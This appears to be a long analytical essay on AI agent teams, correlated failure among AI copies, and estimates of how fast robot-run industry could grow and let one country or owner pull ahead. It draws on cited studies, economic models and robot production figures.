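As an invented example, suppose an AI has a context window of a million tokens and each report is a thousand tokens long. One coordinator could then read reports from 1,000 robots, so an industry with a million robots would need 1,000 coordinators and one more above them. This is a very flat organisation, since human managers who each supervised ten people would need six layers to cover a million workers. But the robots' reports would come to a billion tokens, and only a million tokens would reach the top. If a few hundred turbines begin to vibrate slightly and the coordinators leave this out of their summaries because they misjudge its importance, the top copy won't know to ask about it.

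Larger windows raise this limit, and copies don't have to communicate in words. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, notes in *AGIs as collectives* that they could exchange data at an arbitrarily high rate. He still expects separate agents to work together less efficiently than the parts of one mind trained as a whole, just as a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But a group can reorganise itself far more easily than a brain can.

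### What happened when researchers put AI agents in teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of AI agents working in teams, mostly using GPT-4-era models. The teams were built with seven popular software frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%. About 44% of the failures came from how people had set up the teams, such as giving agents unclear roles. Another 32% came from agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, and 24% from weak checking of the results. In one case, an agent had read that a login required a phone number but didn't tell the supervising agent, which kept supplying the wrong kind of username, though neither agent had anything to gain from this. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable individuals can fail if its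 structure is bad.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested structure more directly. They gave six kinds of task to up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had each model work alone or in four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In the second, they discussed everything with each other. In the third, a lead agent divided up the work and checked it. The fourth was like the third, but with some direct discussion between the other agents. All the arrangements had the same total computing budget.

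| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but the results varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read the regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, asked a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the crafting to a third. The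 agents spent much of their budget on messages.

Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since there was less to gain and coordinating took just as much effort. If this holds generally, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, though people may then attempt harder tasks.

Mistakes spread further when no agent checked them. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors 17-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a lead agent. These figures measure wasted work in the agents' records, and the teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other coordination overhead, the spread of errors explained little of the difference in results.

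Larger teams were less efficient. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and beyond three or four agents, each had too little of the fixed budget left to reason well. A robotic industry would not have to share one small budget among its workers. The test therefore shows whether a team uses a given amount of computing better than one agent, but not what a very large team could do with far more computing.

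### Has the gap closed?

Models have improved a great deal since those tests. The clearest comparison comes from two attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that dozens of copies of its Claude model had done this in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the copies lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. Each copy could then see what to prove next and reuse what the others had proved. This fits Cemri and colleagues' view that structure matters as well as ability.

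Two months later, a newer model built the structure itself. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the experiment in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, worked without Prove2Me and with almost no human involvement. Within ten minutes the lead agent had set up a shared database for assigning tasks, posting plans and recording finished work. After about 27 minutes it postponed 47 of the statements to be proved and moved nearly all the agents to ten easier ones. An agent had earlier put the chance of completing the hardest part at under 1%. The lead agent assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they divided it into 2,418 subtasks.

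The team finished in 28.7 hours. If all 1,000 agents were busy throughout, a single agent working at the same pace would have needed more than three years. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first project, but it had a newer model and started with 47 proved results from the earlier work, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better organisation.

Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a prototype operating system that more than 1,000 agents wrote in eight days and that boots on a laptop. Earlier in 2026, a team of 16 agents produced a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, for $20,000. Carlini recounts in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that at one stage all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Letting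 an existing compiler handle most of the files solved the problem by giving each agent different bugs to find.

Sharing progress seems to be what allows a team to grow. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system in which agents write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. When the agents shared their progress, giving one team more computing was better than starting a second team, up to about 1,200 calls to the model. For an agent that worked through a task in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls.

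In the successful cases, the work could be split into parts with clear boundaries, and a computer could check many of the parts at once. An agent can use another agent's theorem without following the proof. Manufacturing is partly like this, since a factory can use another factory's bolts without knowing how they were made, and can check with a gauge whether they fit. But a bad weld may take years to crack, and no quick test can show whether a war plan is good.

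The gap remains for work that is harder to divide or check. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a 2026 finding that a single agent with the same tools and information often matches a team at much lower cost. It also covers evidence that debating agents can pressure each other into dropping a correct minority view. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) classifies the ways such discussions go wrong, but it includes only those that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't give a failure rate for teams in general.

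### When every copy makes the same mistake

Better models can still share blind spots. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong then tested these two newer models and four others on such tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

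On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which could be a serious weakness in an organisation made of copies. A copy reviewing another copy's work would probably like it for the same reasons the other copy produced it.

Correlated errors also limit what redundancy can achieve. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes having several agents do each step and vote on the result. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra agents only add cost.

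The same logic applies to factories. Suppose 100 factories each have a 1% annual chance of a fault serious enough to shut them down. They could run separate systems that fail independently, or one shared system with a 1% annual chance of a fault that stops them all. They could also run ten different systems, with ten factories on each.

| | Plants lost per year on average | Chance of losing at least one plant | Chance of losing ten or more | Chance of losing all 100 |
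|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems | 1 | 63% | less than 1 in 10 million | effectively zero |
| Ten systems | 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% | effectively zero |
| One system | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The average loss is the same in each row. The single system is usually better, because in 99 years out of 100 nothing goes wrong. But over 20 years it has an 18% chance of at least one total stoppage, and stopping everything at once is worse than 100 separate stoppages. When one plant fails, the others can cover for it and make its spare parts. When all of them fail, including the plants that make repair robots, there may be nothing left to restart them with. An enemy would also need to find only one weakness to stop the whole system.

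A single system might still be safer overall. Its owner could spend the whole safety budget on testing it and copy each fix to every plant. If that cut the chance of a shared fault to 0.2%, the average loss would fall by four fifths, though a total stoppage would still be much more likely than with separate systems. An owner who mainly wants cheap steel might accept that risk, but one preparing for war might not.

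Separate ownership doesn't guarantee variety either. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at thousands of unconnected organisations, including airlines and hospitals. A hundred robot firms that all rent the same AI would be exposed to the same kind of failure, while a single owner of all the plants could avoid it by running several different AIs. So correlated failure is a reason to avoid relying on one system, whoever owns the plants.

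### Fewer independent experiments

Relying on copies of the same AI also makes it harder to find new methods. Suppose ten engineering teams each try a different battery design, and each design has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%. If ten copies of the same AI study the same evidence and all choose the same design, the chance is 20%.

An AI organisation could recover much of the benefit by telling its copies to try different designs, but it would still rely on the same judgement to decide which designs to try and when to abandon them. In *WybeCoder*, beyond about 1,200 calls, adding a second team was a better use of computing than enlarging the first, which suggests that separate attempts are worth having even when the agents are the same.

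Outside competition is harder to replace. If every smelter in an organisation uses the same furnace recipe and wastes 10% of its energy, that waste will look normal in the organisation's accounts. Internal prices won't reveal it, because they all include its cost. A rival with a more efficient recipe would reveal it by selling the metal for less. Rohin Shah, who raised the loss of this kind of information in the exchange with Dai, guessed that the effect would be small. It would probably be larger for a controller running the whole world's industry than for one running a single country's, which could still compare its costs with those of foreign producers.

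### Many specialised services or one agent?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, expects AI to develop as a large collection of specialised systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded job, such as designing a circuit or checking code, and together they can do what a general agent could. Some would develop better services, so progress wouldn't require an agent that rewrites itself. Drexler argues that by the time such an agent was easy to build, the world would already have superintelligent-level capabilities, and the agent would add little.

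Rose Hadshar also tentatively doubts that a single system would take everything over. Removing the difficulty of coordinating people would lift one limit on the size of organisations, but larger organisations might then run into others. Her examples are less creativity and a higher risk of correlated failures and security weaknesses. She suspects that many different specialised systems might outcompete a monoculture, and doubts that economies of scale would let one country dominate without a large capability gap.

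Dai replied to Drexler that services built for different tasks would have principal-agent problems with each other, as separate firms do. A single agent would avoid these problems, so it could do research on improving itself faster than a collection of services with the same resources. Competition would therefore push the economy from services towards one agent. Shah agreed that the services would probably have these problems, but thought the main argument for Drexler's picture was that services are easier to build.

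Dai's answer assumes that specialised services would have different aims, but they could all be loyal to one owner, as could Krier's many cheaper models. And an agent big enough to run an industry would in practice be many copies, which would have to divide the work and share information much as services do. So the dispute is mostly about whether the savings from shared aims are larger than the losses from having less variety.

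Competition may lead to the wrong balance between the two. The 100 plants on a single system lose nothing in most years, and their owner pays to develop only one AI. A competitor that developed ten different systems would have higher costs every year and might go out of business before the variety could save it. Dai could therefore be right about where competition leads even if Hadshar is right about the risks.

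## How fast could automated industry outgrow an economy that relies on human workers?

The strengths and weaknesses of a single AI organisation would matter more if industry could grow very quickly, because a producer that reinvests its output can turn a small lead into a large one. Today the supply of workers holds growth back. A firm can buy a second lathe, but it also needs someone to run it. If robots ran the lathes, and the lathes made parts for more robots, industry could build its own workforce.

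Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast this loop could run. They call their work a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They don't expect any single robot to copy itself. Instead, many factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole set. They describe three stages:

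- AI-directed human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them, advises them and reorganises the factory around what it learns.
- Fully autonomous robot factories. Robots replace the workers, including the workers who make robots.
- Nanotechnology. Machines on an atomic scale build almost anything. Small things copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this loop to start later and run more slowly than the one in which AI improves AI. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but factories would need years to make millions of robots.

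### A tenfold gain before the robots arrive?

Davidson and Hadshar think AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They allow a factor of 2 for individual workers, since the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. They allow a factor of 3 for better-run organisations, roughly the gap between top firms and average ones. Office workers who move to manual jobs once AI does their old ones provide another factor of 2. Multiplied together, these give 12, which they round down to 10.

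This is probably too high. Top firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller figure in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs, and he attributes only a third of the spread between good and bad factories to things AI could fix, such as management. Ten times the output would also need roughly ten times the steel and electricity, and power stations take time to build even if workers get good advice.

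### How long would the first doubling take?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robot doubling time, which is how long robot factories would take to double the stock of robots and other automated machinery. They estimate it in two ways, both assuming today's machines and plentiful AI to run them.

American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made nothing but more buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to duplicate what they had. Superhuman management might cut that by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

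The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night and is twice as productive per hour as a labourer on $40,000 a year, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen this payback time, because a rapid expansion would need new factories, and finishing a building in weeks instead of the usual one or two years would cost far more. Their main text again puts the first doubling "on the order of a year", but their appendix closes with "a few years".

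Neither estimate includes the power stations, mines and roads that factories depend on. Binder included them in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* by using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. His calculation extends the planning equation x = Ax + d:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

As before, x is total output and Ax is what industry uses up to make it. Dx replaces equipment that wears out. B lists the buildings and machines that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new buildings and machines needed to grow at rate g. Final demand drops out because we assume, for now, that nobody consumes anything.

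Suppose an economy makes a single good, and each unit of yearly output uses up 0.5 units of inputs, wears out 0.1 units of machinery and needs 0.8 units of machinery to make. That leaves 0.4 units to reinvest, so the growth rate g is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 a year, and output doubles every 1.4 years. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible g for an economy with many goods. Binder then added the costs that the simple version ignores.

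| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with wartime shifts (months) | Doubling time with no downtime at all (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy costs twice as high | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 14 | 9 |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 | 15 |

So Binder's figures broadly support a doubling time of about a year, without any new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. In the third part of the series, he lets factories change their methods to suit cheap robot labour, for instance by leaving out offices and driver's cabs or returning to older processes that used more workers and less machinery. Doubling then takes four to eight months.

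These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. Machinery makes up 1% of American output but would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the shift to that mix would take if people's consumption never fell below today's level. Machinery and metals would double within months. Electricity would take about four years to double, because it is already a large industry and every power station needs a lot of capital. It would then double again in about two years. The one-year doubling time therefore applies only after a slower start, and it assumes robots good enough to replace every worker.

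### Does speeding up mean it all happens within six years?

If growth stayed at one doubling a year, output would rise about a thousandfold in ten years. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up, because things usually get cheaper as people make more of them. Across the whole economy, cost has halved after about three doublings of production. In most of the industries they looked at, halving the cost took between one and ten doublings. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They conclude that the growth rate would probably double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots.

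Start at one year per doubling, and halve that time after every three doublings. The first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

total time = 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 3 / (1 − 1/2) = 6 years

If the doubling time halves after every doubling, all the doublings together take 2 years, and if it halves after every five doublings, they take 10 years. The number of robots would be infinite by then, which is impossible, so the doubling time must stop falling at some point. Suppose it never goes below three months.

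| Doublings | Number of robots, compared with the start | Years taken if the doubling time keeps halving | Years taken if it never goes below three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 64 times | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 512 times | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 5.6 | 6 |
| 15 | 32,768 times | 5.8 | 6.75 |
| 30 | about a billion times | 5.99 | 10.5 |

Once the doubling time reaches the three-month floor, every further doubling takes three months, so the total time keeps growing instead of converging to a limit. Growth is still enormous, at 16-fold a year, but it is ordinary exponential growth. Davidson and Hadshar set their own floor at days or weeks, based on how fast animals can multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

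A fixed delay in construction is enough to remove the convergence, even without a strict floor. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has only one kind of machine, where

g = a × e^(−gτ)

Here a is how much new machinery each machine makes in a year, and τ (tau) is the delay before the new machinery starts work. With a six-month delay, if each machine makes one new machine a year, the stock doubles in about 12 months, compared with 8 if there were no delay. If the machines are ten times as productive, doubling takes three months instead of 25 days. If they are a hundred times as productive, it takes six weeks instead of two and a half days. Each improvement helps less than the one before. As costs keep falling, the time per doubling shrinks roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 instead of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, so with the delay, the total time for successive doublings grows without limit.

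### Would metal, energy or parts run out?

Of the metals, copper would cause the most trouble. Miners worked ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and work ore with about 0.5% now. Halving the grade means crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would mine ore with about 0.15% copper and need 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Somewhere around 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains but sits inside other minerals, and extracting it takes perhaps a hundred to a thousand times as much energy.

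For the first few doublings, this hardly matters. Mining is only about 1% of output, and iron and aluminium are plentiful, so Binder finds that worse ore would slow growth by just 0.02 a year. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. But Binder says his copper estimate probably breaks down at ten times today's size, which is only a little over three doublings, and the table above covers thirty. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never yet capped economic growth, and that the human body shows a capable machine can consist mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. This suggests that some solution exists, though nobody knows how to build such a robot.

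Opening mines is slow, too. Large mines that began producing in the 2010s took about 16 years on average from discovery to first output. Exploration, studies and permits took most of that time, and construction took only a few years. AI could speed up the studies, but drilling and digging would still take time, so industry would have to rely on existing mines at first.

Energy is a tighter limit. According to Binder, the construction needed for an economy four times the size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy running on solar panels and batteries, or on nuclear power, would double in around a year and a half instead of 11 months. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* raised a related limit for solar-powered factories. Today's panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used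 to make them, so even if all their electricity went into making more panels, their number couldn't double in less than about eight months. Better panels would shorten this time.

Chips and robots make up a small part of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, where data centres account for 0.5% and robot manufacturing for 1.4%. But chip plants are slow to start up, since engineers need time to reduce the share of faulty chips. Binder also treats the United States as if it didn't trade, although it buys its most advanced chips mainly from Taiwan. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) claims that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in Binder's earlier table, that rise lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be very fast, but about two fifths slower.

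The scarcest robot parts are currently precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Epoch AI calculates that the world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought any. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Epoch AI thinks reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were high enough, because reducers don't have to be made as precisely as chips.

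Binder doubts that robots need such good hands. People with amputations farm and weld using a hook with two rigid fingers, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. He thinks the missing part has been a mind to control the robots. If so, dexterity depends mainly on progress in AI, and the shortage of reducers is a less serious problem.

### Weak links

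Economists have a more general objection based on Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories need only a small fraction of the labour they once did to make the same goods. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with goods. As machines make more things cheaply, spending shifts towards whatever still needs people, and growth in the whole economy slows to the rate at which productivity in those jobs improves.

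Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such jobs weak links. Suppose that AI does a set of tasks infinitely well, and that those tasks now account for a share s of GDP. Output then rises to

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its present level. Here σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If it is close to 0, the tasks are like the ingredients of a cake, and extra flour can't replace eggs. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Automating all of today's software work, about 2% of GDP, would then add less than 1% to output. Automating all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, would add 18%.

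But the formula assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If all those office workers moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the formula would give a gain of about 48% for an economy split evenly between cognitive labour, physical labour and machines. Binder uses this point in his reply, arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short again. Jones and Tonetti get a gain of about 3.6 times for the same case because they hold the output of the remaining human tasks fixed. Binder is probably closer to right in the long run, but retraining office workers for physical jobs takes time.

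Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. If AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The paper is preliminary, and one of its main inputs, the share of tasks that machines have taken over, comes from asking ChatGPT. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links have gone.

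Other models differ mainly in what they assume about the hardest tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones and that machines can never do some physical tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using machines produces data that improves them, and automation spreads fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect. Each model's result depends mostly on its assumptions, so neither can show whether the last few tasks can be automated.

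The effect on power depends on which tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the wiring would slow down a mine or an arms factory. Binder therefore measures physical output rather than GDP, which also counts services such as kindergartens. A ruler building up weapons would care about the output of steel and drones, which could double every year or two while GDP, held back by expensive care and teaching, grew much more slowly.

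### What do economists expect?

Most economists do not expect explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. They expect American GDP to grow by about 2.5% a year. The survey also included a rapid scenario for 2030, in which robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, and their median growth forecast under it was 3.5% a year, with a range of 1% to 7% for 2050.

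They gave several reasons. Earlier technologies such as electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and energy and chips are in short supply. An ageing population and trade wars would also slow growth. Some economists also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. Forecasts for the next decade alone tend to be lower still. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that estimates 0.7.

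Binder thinks such forecasts in effect predict that full automation won't happen. This seems true of Acemoglu's estimate, which covers only the next ten years. It fits the survey less well, since the economists forecast 3.5% even when asked to assume robots that could do nearly all industrial work. Either they gave a lot of weight to delays in adoption, which Binder thinks would postpone the explosion by a few years at most, or they didn't really accept the premise. Twenty years is a long time for factories to take to adopt robots that are faster than people, so I-beams and power lines seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

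### Where robots stand in late 2026

The number of industrial robots in use passed 5 million in 2025, up 9% from a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At 9% growth a year, the number in use doubles in about eight years. To double it in one year, factories would have to add 5 million robots, about eight times as many as they install now.

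Most of these machines are arms fixed in one place. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of new machines handle goods or feed other machines, and 16% weld or solder. Outside factories, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, and nearly half of them moved goods, according to the federation's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026).

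Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Production has been doubling every six months, but from such a small base that this is a poor guide to future growth. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if the supply of reducers (the gearboxes in robot joints) grew fast. The forecast assumes that human engineers and workers do the building, so it doesn't account for robots making more robots.

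Parts of that loop already exist. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years run unlit production lines where robots assemble other robots and can go for weeks without anybody present. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless lorries and ore trains from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 km away. In both places, people still do the repairs, and people designed the lines and wrote the software. Finding out why a conveyor keeps jamming is the kind of varied work that industrial robots do worst. If AI learns to do it, existing plants could drop many of their remaining workers quite quickly. If it doesn't, the need for human mechanics will grow with the number of machines and limit how fast the loop can expand.

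### How much of this needs a single controller?

Very little of the growth in these estimates comes from central control. Binder's second post imagines a planner who decides which industries to expand, but only to find the fastest route. In a real economy, he expects machinery prices to jump and investors to put large sums into making more of it. His tables also assume no economies of scale, so each industry uses the same inputs per unit of output whatever its size. Under that assumption, a small automated economy grows at the same rate as a large one, and a thousand owners trading at competitive prices could in theory match a single owner. The calculation therefore can't show that a single owner would do better.

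A controller might still do better in ways the tables leave out, such as finishing a power station just as the factory that needs it opens. If this cut the average delay on buildings from six months to three, Binder's figures for wartime shifts would give a growth rate of 0.70 a year instead of 0.66, and a doubling time of 11.9 months instead of 12.6. After five years, the central industry would be 33 times its original size and the distributed one 27 times. Most of the gain comes from the robots, as in the invented example at the start, but a lead of a fifth could matter in a war, and that lead would keep growing.

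A controller could also reinvest more, by keeping people's living standards where they are and putting everything else into machines. In Binder's table, consumption slows growth more than any other single factor, lengthening the doubling time from 14 months to 26. But Binder expects competing owners to reinvest most of their output anyway, since any who don't will soon be much smaller than the rest. A controller with no rivals would be under the least pressure to reinvest. Governments can also force high saving through taxes while leaving the machines with their owners.

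Learning could make the biggest difference between having one owner and having many. If costs halve with every three doublings of production, and each of 1,000 equal owners learns only from its own robots, each has a thousandth of the experience a single owner would have. That is about ten doublings fewer, which would make their robots about ten times as expensive. No small owner could survive that, and mergers or failures would leave the industry in a few hands. But the industries behind these learning curves mostly had many competing firms, which bought the same equipment, hired each other's engineers and copied each other's products. Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, came out of such an industry. If robot owners learn from each other as chip makers did, or all rent their AI from one supplier, the tenfold gap mostly disappears.

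## Could one country or company leave the rest behind?

Countries, like robot owners, can share what they learn or keep it to themselves. A country that automated first and didn't share its knowledge might pull away from all the others. So far, growth has mostly not changed the relative sizes of the leading economies. Suppose one economy produces 60 and another 40, and both double in 30 years, roughly the recent pace. They then produce 120 and 80, and the larger one still has 60% of the total.

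Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain one after AGI just by out-producing everyone else, without attacking anybody. He leaves aside whether others would go to war to stop it, and treats his conclusions as tentative.

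### Why a lead can widen

Davidson represents growth in which machines build more machines with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years, and the growth rate at any moment is a constant k times current output. If k is 0.001, the economy of 60 initially grows at 6% a year and the economy of 40 at 4%. After 15 years the first produces 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 and the second 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100.

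| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Eight months later the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so the doubling time has to stop falling somewhere. The smaller economy could still end up far behind. Both follow the same curve, and the smaller reaches any given size 8 years and 4 months after the larger. If the doubling time stopped falling at ten years, this delay would be less than one doubling time, and the larger economy would end up 1.8 times the size of the smaller. It would end up 18 times the size if the doubling time stopped falling at two years, and about 320 times if it stopped at one. This fits Davidson's remark that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up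 with nearly everything.

The formula assumes that an economy grows faster because it is bigger. The lead stays constant in Binder's calculations because they don't make this assumption. Size speeds up growth if a bigger economy learns more, for instance by building more robots and running more experiments. The leader then keeps its advantage only as long as others can't easily learn the same things.

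### Trade and missing parts

Countries that trade with each other grow somewhat like one large economy, so Davidson compares trading blocs instead of single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the technology at once and the United States cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

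Davidson thinks the leader in AI could get that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share cannot rise eightfold. But if its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be 73%, close to the 70% he suggests. A bloc could get there more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

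A country with more than half of world output would still depend on foreign parts. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country that broke with ASML would have to rediscover much of what the company knows. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would keep that share, and because it could survive the break, it could bargain for a trade deal that kept it ahead. It could also separate gradually and grow more slowly for a while. Davidson argues that if output were doubling every few weeks, economic dominance would be worth a few weeks of slower growth.

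This answer depends on a quick recovery and on equal damage. In the formula, smaller economies grow more slowly, so economies cut from 60 and 40 to 20 and 13 would need 45 years instead of 15 to reach the same 86% share. If the leader's output fell by two thirds while everyone else's halved, the lead would disappear, because both sides would be left with 20.

### Copying

Davidson finds the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of inventions from the leader to others, fairly convincing. Copying is easier than inventing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting methods that others had worked out. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers can also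 train their own models on a rival's output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

The leading country's companies would help spread its inventions. Suppose American companies have the best AI. It is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries, so the companies would compete to sell it there. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots. If one company had a monopoly on such AI, it could take most of the profit, but if several competed, the factory's owners might keep most of it. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If the American government banned these sales, its companies would lose a great deal of revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

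Kokotajlo expected copying to help less than Davidson did. People need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, he argued, even if the inventor becomes a hundred times faster. Leaks would also become rarer once AIs did the research, since few humans would know anything worth leaking. Davidson replied that the copiers would have capable AI too, perhaps rented from the leader, so copying would speed up along with inventing. They still disagreed about how fast the leader could build. It would win if it could build most of the world's useful machinery before others had AI of similar quality. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead might be enough, while Davidson found it hard to know whether machinery could double in under three months so soon.

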